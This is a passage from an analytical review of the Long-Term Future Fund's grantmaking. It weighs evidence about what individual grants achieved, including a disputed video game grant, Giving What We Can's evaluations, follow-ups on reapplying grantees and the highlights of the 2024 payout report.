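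Sempere's categories cannot settle the matter because the top one, "more successful than expected", has no upper limit. It could include both a grant that did slightly better than planned and one that changed the field. Another commenter wanted a further category for extreme successes, since what matters is whether any grant belongs there, and Sempere agreed that leaving out total value was one of the weakest parts of his review. The first commenter observed that Sempere's table is consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the impact, and that even a grant that fell short of the managers' hopes could be the one that did so.

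Someone else proposed reading the table as a test of calibration, meaning how well the managers' expectations matched the results. Of the 17 grants with known outcomes, six did better than expected, five did as expected and six did worse. This even split is mildly reassuring, but the managers had published no forecasts to check. Sempere inferred their expectations from the write-ups two years later, already knowing the results, so the balance may partly reflect his own sense of what was reasonable. It would also disappear if most of the six grants with unknown outcomes had gone badly.

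### The video game

In *Review of past grants* (2024), Nicolae, a donor, looked through the fund's public grants database and picked out one entry. In July 2022 the fund had approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games, a small company, to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae reported finding no trace of the game online apart from the fund's own entry. The company had released one earlier game, a city simulator, and had since abandoned it.

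Nicolae wrote that there were numerous other cases, many of them worse: digital creators who had barely produced anything, expensive career changes, and independent researchers with no published papers. Nicolae did not name them, saying that they were individuals. Several commenters complained of cherry-picking, and one asked for a sample that was not selected for either failures or successes. Without such a sample, the post is good evidence about one grant but very weak evidence about the fund as a whole.

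The fund manager who had been the main evaluator largely conceded the point, saying that the grant looked bad in retrospect and that they probably would not make it again. They had approved it, they said, at the height of a boom driven partly by money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when good projects were hard to find. They also argued that early-stage software projects usually fail, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent engineer's time at market rates. A second manager guessed that the grant had not met the fund's standard even in 2022. That is a more serious admission because it concerns the decision itself, whereas the first manager mostly regretted how the grant turned out.

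Hits-based giving justifies some failures better than others. One commenter usefully distinguished content that reaches nobody from content that never appears. It is hard to predict whether a game will catch on, so a funder of games must expect most to have little effect. It should be much easier to predict whether a paid developer will deliver any game at all, and if many of the fund's creators had delivered nothing, that would suggest a problem with vetting. The evaluator's comparison with start-ups partly answers this, since start-ups often fail before they have a product. But investors in start-ups own a share of the rare success and can usually see how their money is being spent. A representative of the fund said they believed the developer had put in the promised hours.

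Nicolae also calculated that $100,000 could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives or paid for about 4,000 cataract operations. A commenter pointed out that the fund could not have spent its money on either, because its donors had given it for the long-term future. The comparison does apply to donors choosing between funds. Nicolae complained more broadly that such donors expected analysis like GiveWell's. The grant's evaluator said that nobody working on the long-term future could supply that level of rigour, and that anyone who wanted it should not give to the Long-Term Future Fund. The second manager said the fund's average grant was about $40,000 and GiveWell's was more than $5 million, so the fund could not put nearly as much work into each one.

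The thread also discussed another game, which the fund had not paid for. This free browser game about an AI that makes paperclips had drawn more than 450,000 players in 11 days. The second manager thought it was fun and faithful to the ideas, but knew of nobody whose work or opinions it had changed, and so doubted that games were worth funding. The evaluator replied that they knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. A third commenter said it had helped them understand the arguments when they later read a book on the subject. Since two managers of the same fund could not agree on whether a famous, finished game had achieved anything, an outsider searching online is unlikely to do better at judging an obscure grant.

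Gooen suggested that spending 2% to 8% of the fund's budget on evaluation would be reasonable, but doubted that funders would like it. Another commenter proposed 2% and thought that $60,000 would buy four to six months of a very competent reviewer's time. Two percent of what the fund gave out between January 2022 and April 2023 would have been about $243,000, enough for well over a year of such work at that rate. Outside reviews were so scarce that a commenter who had looked for assessments of EA Funds' grants in 2022 believed there had never been any, until someone linked to Sempere's review.

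### Giving What We Can's evaluation

In late 2023, Giving What We Can published a professional review, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, to decide which grantmakers and charity evaluators it could rely on when advising donors. Its researchers asked each organisation for information, identified the questions that would decide their conclusion, sent these to the organisation for comment and then investigated them. They spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence.

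Giving What We Can named the Long-Term Future Fund a top-rated fund and assigned it half the budget of its own new fund for catastrophic risks. It did so because the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, had plenty of room for more money, and had no clearly better alternative in the area that the charity knew of. None of these reasons is a finding about what past grants had achieved. In the same round, the charity recommended EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund partly because its recent grants looked good enough, but it made no such statement about the Long-Term Future Fund.

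The third reason is also weaker than it sounds, because the charity chose to examine only two organisations in each area. The other one here was Longview Philanthropy's Longtermism Fund, which received the other half of the money. The researchers found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund, so "top-rated" meant that the Long-Term Future Fund was as good a choice as the only other fund they had studied.

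The researchers wanted the fund to answer applicants faster, and to improve the quantity, diversity and quality of the reasoning it recorded for its grants. They blamed both weaknesses mainly on the fund's difficulty keeping up with a surge in applications. The thin records are a problem for a verdict that rests on the fund's process, because they make that process hard to check. The researchers acknowledged that they had various conflicts of interest, lacked expertise, and had limited access to information, partly because the fund had not been set up with evaluation in mind.

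Some donors missed these qualifications. One wrote on the EA Forum that the charity's presentation had led them to think the fund was at least comparable to GiveWell, until they looked at what it funded. The former staff member who had written the report replied that the aim was to help donors do the most good given their own worldview, which may mean recommending something less thoroughly vetted. A donor who thinks AI might kill everyone could reasonably prefer this fund to a better-documented health charity. That reasoning supports the recommendation, but donors could follow it only if they knew that the standard of proof varied between causes.

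*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed a second evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund among Giving What We Can's next priorities, but the fund closed before this could happen. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the charity approached eight potential evaluators for 2026, and only one, a nuclear weapons fund, was available and ready. The charity nevertheless kept the Long-Term Future Fund as a recipient of donations arriving before October 2026, because it believed the outgoing managers could still spend the money well. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have made enough grants to judge.

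## What grantees and the fund have reported about results

Outsiders have reviewed very few of the fund's grants, so most of the evidence about results comes from the fund's managers and grantees. A commenter on the April 2019 report asked how the managers planned to follow up and what success would look like for each grant. Oliver Habryka replied that he would like to follow up, but that doing it properly required continuous contact with grantees, which none of the managers had time for. Instead, he expected to evaluate past grants when grantees reapplied, as he thought many would. He also thought he would evaluate the grants better when a funding decision depended on it.

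The plan to review only reapplications took little work, but it left out some of the worst results and some of the best. Some grantees who didn't reapply will have given up after a project failed. Others will have done well enough to find a job or a larger funder, which is what Habryka hoped would happen to the fund's early projects.

The fund did hear from grantees who never reapplied. A manager said in a later question-and-answer session that CEA required every grantee to submit a progress report on how they had spent the money. The managers also looked back informally at grants that had been controversial or had gone especially well or badly. This manager wanted to be more systematic, but thought most grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation. Occasionally the fund made payment depend on results. In 2021 it helped to fund Josh Jacobson's research into protecting the health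 and productivity of people in the field, and held back half the money until he had sent a satisfactory report after six months.

Donors in the same session asked whether managers wrote down forecasts of what a grant would achieve. Habryka said they did not. At LessWrong, a useful set of forecasts took him five to ten hours, and he doubted that five disagreeable people could quickly agree on what to measure. The questioner replied that managers need not agree, since each could forecast whatever they thought mattered. Another commenter suggested asking managers whether they would still be excited about a grant in one, two and ten years. A representative of EA Funds liked this but wanted someone outside the fund to give the later rating, because managers could too easily find reasons to stay pleased with a grant.

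One manager pointed out that the scores managers already gave applications could help answer the old question of whether grants that one manager loved turn out better than grants that everyone mildly liked. Three years later, in the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) described a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people new to AI safety. One manager strongly supported the grant and two others who had studied it were unconvinced, but it passed in a vote. The report appeals to hits-based giving to defend the fund's habit of making grants that only one manager strongly supports, but cites no results from earlier grants chosen this way.

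### Second looks in 2021

The spring 2021 round shows how closely managers examined past grants when people reapplied. At least six of its 27 grants went to people or projects the fund had supported in 2019.

Habryka scrutinised the AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects in teams, most closely. The fund gave it $25,000 in April 2019 and $41,000 that August. In April he was not sure he had seen significant positive outcomes from earlier camps. By August it was the grant he felt least certain about, partly because no alignment researchers seemed to have commented on what the participants had produced. In their application, quoted by EA Funds, the organisers credited the first two camps with two conference papers, several software projects and about ten blog posts, and with bringing several people into the field sooner. They also acknowledged that counterfactual effects were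 hard to evaluate.

Before recommending another $85,000 for the camp in 2021, Habryka surveyed some past participants and spoke to others who had since done promising work. Some reported very substantial benefits, and none had noticed substantial harm. At worst, they thought the camp had been a slightly less valuable use of their time than the alternative. He still thought the mentoring was weak. In 2019, he and a colleague at CEA had feared that a bad experience might drive talented people away from the field. His follow-up was poorly suited to detecting this, because those people would be the hardest to find and the least likely to answer a survey. The fund's money probably mattered a good deal to the camp, since Habryka called the fund its "most central and reliable funder".

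Alex Turner's case is more informative because Habryka was sceptical at first. Turner, a doctoral student in computer science, was working on impact measures, which are equations meant to measure how much an AI changes its surroundings so that designers can limit its side effects. Habryka admired Turner for teaching himself mathematics, publishing his ideas early and asking for criticism. But he thought the research was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems, and said he probably would not have recommended the $30,000 grant without endorsements from researchers he trusted.

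The fund gave Turner another $30,000 in 2020, to study when and why AI designs would seek power, and a third $30,000 in 2021. By the second grant, Habryka was quite happy with the quality of the work. He remained doubtful about impact measures but was "substantially more open" to learning something from them, and several people had told him that Turner's work had changed how they thought about alignment. He also praised Turner's series of explanatory posts, *Reframing Impact*. Habryka's early doubts make his praise stronger evidence, though he was still judging a grant he had recommended. For the third grant he did little new investigation and mostly quoted his earlier opinions. Turner already had a place on a doctoral programme and was supporting himself by teaching, so the first grant most plausibly gave him more time for research and probably did not decide whether he entered the field.

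Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 in April 2019 for independent research on AI forecasting. Habryka had only glanced at her work. He supported the grant mainly because she had recently left a research group and needed time to find the right place in the field, and he said he would read her work far more closely if she applied again. By 2021 she had received a second grant and was asking for a third, and Daniel Eth, a guest manager, reviewed her work. She had completed a report comparing the brains of birds and primates and drafted another comparing biological evolution with deep learning. Eth thought the questions were important and neglected and the methods mostly reasonable, but both projects relied on very few data points. He also thought her research had received less attention than it deserved, and he was not sure that working alone suited her best.

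He recommended a further $80,401. The fund's money had clearly produced research on the questions McCaslin had proposed. Habryka had mainly wanted it to support her until she found a role with others, which she had not yet done. Eth also gave her some useful advice, which was to share unfinished work more widely.

In August 2019, the fund gave Sören Mindermann $36,982 to make his doctorate at Oxford more productive by paying for things like taxis and prepared meals. When he applied again, Adam Gleave estimated that $20,000 a year might buy two to eight extra productive hours a week, or $50 to $200 an hour. Gleave was very keen to buy a typical junior researcher's time at the lower price and leaned against it at the higher one. Mindermann's publications were strong, including a paper in *Science* on government measures against COVID-19, but Gleave thought that none of the work had been aimed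 directly at improving the long-term future. He estimated about a 25% chance that Mindermann would not change direction within three years, and said he would regret the grant in that case. This forecast gives a probability and a deadline in one sentence, which counts against the view that forecasting grants was too laborious to try.

The other two write-ups contain much less about results. Habryka renewed his support for David Manheim, who was studying how different risks from AI are related, because nothing had contradicted his earlier trust in Manheim's judgement. Asya Bergal cited good work by Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin in support of their small joint project, but did not discuss what either had done with the fund's earlier money. A manager therefore looked again at anyone who reapplied, but did not always ask what their last grant had achieved.

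### Other grants of April 2019

CFAR received $150,000. Habryka, who disclosed his working connection with the organisation, thought its introductory workshops had done a lot of good by teaching people to reason together and drawing them into work on existential risk. He was much less sure about its future. The founders and many other early staff had left or stepped back, and CFAR seemed to be struggling to attract talented replacements. The remaining staff did not seem excited about the workshops, and he thought they cared more about personal productivity than about finding the truth.

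Habryka recommended the money anyway, mainly to prevent a crisis. CFAR had cancelled its usual fundraiser while it investigated mistakes it had made over a community dispute panel, and he thought there was a good chance it would have to lay off much of its staff. He promised to study the organisation before the next round and form a more confident view. In August the managers recommended another $150,000, which the fund never paid. EA Funds lists CFAR among applicants who found money elsewhere or changed their plans, and an established organisation is more likely to have found money elsewhere. If Habryka was right about CFAR's finances, the April grant plausibly saved jobs for several months. But if another funder was willing to support CFAR by late summer, one might also have done so in spring, and the grant's lasting effect would be small. Either way, keeping CFAR open did not resolve his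 doubts about whether its future workshops would be as good.

Ought, an alignment non-profit that the fund had also supported in 2018, received $50,000 and later turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant. In the fund's write-up, Matt Wage repeated the managers' earlier view that Ought was held back more by hiring than by money. The grant was meant partly to show other applicants what kind of organisation the fund liked, and partly to give Ought another source of income, since two donors provided almost all its funding. By the managers' own reasoning, Ought would probably have done much the same without the grant, so the fund can claim little credit for Elicit.

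The $26,250 for Tessa Alexanian's biosecurity summit probably made more difference. She planned to bring biotech companies, amateur biologists and biosecurity researchers together for a day after an industry conference, and Wage put her in touch with experienced people who could help. The event, called Catalyst, had 100 participants, and a retrospective followed in May 2021. The fund's contribution was about $260 per participant. An organiser has to commit to many of the costs before anyone arrives, so without the grant the summit could easily have been smaller or not taken place. The grant's value depends on what participants did differently afterwards, which is hard to trace for a one-day event.

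Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, together about a tenth of the money paid in the round. He called their work deconfusion research, which means trying to clarify the basic concepts of AI safety before anyone builds on them. Nikhil Kunapuli studied ecosystems to learn how a system can explore safely and cope with change. Anand Srinivasan wanted a way to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally. David Girardo sought the basic elements needed to describe layers of abstraction.

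Zhu gave the same brief reasons for supporting the other two as for Srinivasan, and added that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of all three grantees' work. This was sensible, because few other people could judge such research, but he did not say when they would do it, what would count as good work or whether donors would see the results. The check was also not fully independent in Girardo's case, since a MIRI researcher had recommended him for funding. Public output would be a poor substitute for the assessments, because clearer concepts may spread through conversation long before anyone writes a paper. None of the write-ups mentions a current employer, so $30,000 may well have decided whether the grantees could work on these questions full time.

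### Results in the 2024 report

Zhang and colleagues opened the 2024 report with seven highlighted grants, which they chose because the projects were interesting and covered a wide range of the fund's work. The manager who investigated each grant reviewed its entry before publication. Only two entries have a separate passage on outcomes.

One of the two describes a skill-building grant of $40,680 to Gabriel Mukobi for tuition during a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. He was focusing on technical work to support AI governance. Some managers doubted his proposed research, and some were unsure about funding master's degrees at all. They judged him better at setting his own direction than typical graduates of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, although he would have less specialised mentoring.

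Mukobi reported that the grant had let him spend time on study and research that he would otherwise have spent on part-time jobs. He produced several publications and won places on four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to. He also graduated in March instead of June, so he did not need all the money. These are good results, but before the grant he already had a perfect grade average and experience of leading Stanford's AI alignment group. He might have won some of the doctoral places anyway. The extra time is the easiest benefit to credit to the fund. His account also comes from a progress report to his funder, where few people would dwell on what the grant had not changed.

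The second grant was only $1,500, to rent computing power for Joshua Clymer's first technical project in AI safety. Clymer thought that training a model to follow instructions in general might align it even on tasks where people cannot judge its answers. He trained models using feedback from people without expertise and then had experts evaluate the results. The models preferred answers in the style of typical internet text instead of learning to follow instructions in general. Following instructions on easy tasks did not carry over to hard ones, even when the model probably knew the answer. The method looked less promising than Clymer had hoped, but the grant succeeded because other researchers now have a published paper and a benchmark for testing the same problem. Though small, the grant plausibly made the experiments possible.

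A third grant, $40,000 to Logan Smith, drew disagreement. Its stated purpose was to create language-model tools for alignment researchers, but the entry is about sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Linchuan Zhang considered work on this method, by independent researchers and by Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field read a draft and strongly objected, arguing that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because, unlike the independent work, it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to decide.

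Both sides agreed that Anthropic had produced similar work at about the same time or soon after. The field would therefore probably have had the method without the fund, and the grants may have mattered mainly for the people they supported. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. Donors could easily have missed the dispute. Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, reproduces an old description of the fund that lists four "featured grants with outstanding outcomes", and the first has exactly the same description as Smith's.

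An anonymous researcher received $17,000 to look for security weaknesses in new biotechnology. Zhang's boldest claim is that this might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, or at least in the top three. Zhang relied heavily on two outside advisers, who were both positive. Readers cannot check the claim, though secrecy is reasonable when the subject is how biotechnology could be misused. Another funder had already covered most of the period and the fund only made up the difference, so its grant may have added little even if the research was excellent.

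### How managers judged the fund

Managers also gave opinions of the fund as a whole. In August 2019, Habryka roughly estimated that the new round was 25% less cost-effective than the one in April. It was too early to see many results from either round, so he was comparing expectations. He warned readers not to add up his criticisms of individual grants, since he remained very positive about the round. He also promised to say so if he ever thought that valuable grants had run out.

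Bergal reviewed her time as chair in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Her best guess was that the fund had done a lot of good, and she named seven public grants that stood out as "great". They included Robert Miles's videos, the prediction site Manifold Markets, a tournament for forecasting existential risks and the training programme that became MATS. She wrote mostly about the fund's problems, such as slow replies, and wrote little about its impact because she thought payout reports and the grants database already documented most of it. But neither contains much information about what the grants achieved.

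Two of Bergal's choices can be compared with what managers had written in 2021. One was AXRP, a podcast in which Daniel Filan interviews AI safety researchers. Bergal had recommended $5,280 for editing, transcripts and recording space when each episode was getting 200 to 400 downloads, and she thought it was too early to tell how well the show would do. The podcast already existed, so the money probably made it better or easier to continue. Because Bergal had recommended the grant herself, her later praise is not an independent check.

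The other was David Krueger's research group at Cambridge. The fund gave it $200,000 for students and computing, and expected to get up to $120,000 back if another funder supported the group. Gleave hoped the grant would let students who already cared about AI safety work on the subject, and thought its short-term benefits alone only just justified it. At least one later grantee, Mukobi, had interned in the group, and the managers counted this in Mukobi's favour. That is slight evidence that Gleave's reasoning was sound, although Krueger already had his post at Cambridge and would have run some kind of group without the fund.

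The fund chose which grants to publicise by different criteria. Bergal picked the highlights of the late 2021 report for how exciting they had looked beforehand, the 2024 highlights were meant to show the fund's range, and the old page featured grants for their results. Only the last list was chosen for success, but none of the three can be used to estimate how often grants succeed. Grantees' own accounts have a similar problem, because people with good news have more reason to publish it and people who hope for another grant have reason to be tactful.

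In reply to Bergal, a former manager pointed out that even a perfect review of past grants would miss the applicants the fund should have supported but did not. Managers had little time or guidance and relied on their own networks, so they funded people in the movement easily but were much less likely to spot promising outsiders. Ambitious new organisations were also less likely to be funded because they took longer to evaluate. The former manager had left for lack of time. One reason they did not return was their doubt about moving money mainly within existing social circles with so little supervision.

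Some managers were unsure that the fund's overall effect was positive. When people on LessWrong asked whether they could be sure the fund would not support harmful work, several managers replied that they could not give strong assurance. Zhang thought that those who answered were more pessimistic than the typical manager. One difficulty was that research to make AI systems easier to steer can also make them more profitable and speed up their development. In 2026, Lundin nevertheless called the old fund highly impactful and said that many organisations and people had received their first grant from it. That suggests the money mattered, but it does not show what the recipients would have done without it.

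During the 2024 argument about the video game grant, a manager wrote that the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluations but had been unhappy with them, and that finding a better approach should probably be a priority for the next half-year. The manager also said that, judging by progress reports, speculative advocacy projects had rarely worked out, and asked the critic for the other disappointing cases to check them against the fund's internal records. The fund therefore knew more about the results of many grants than donors could see.
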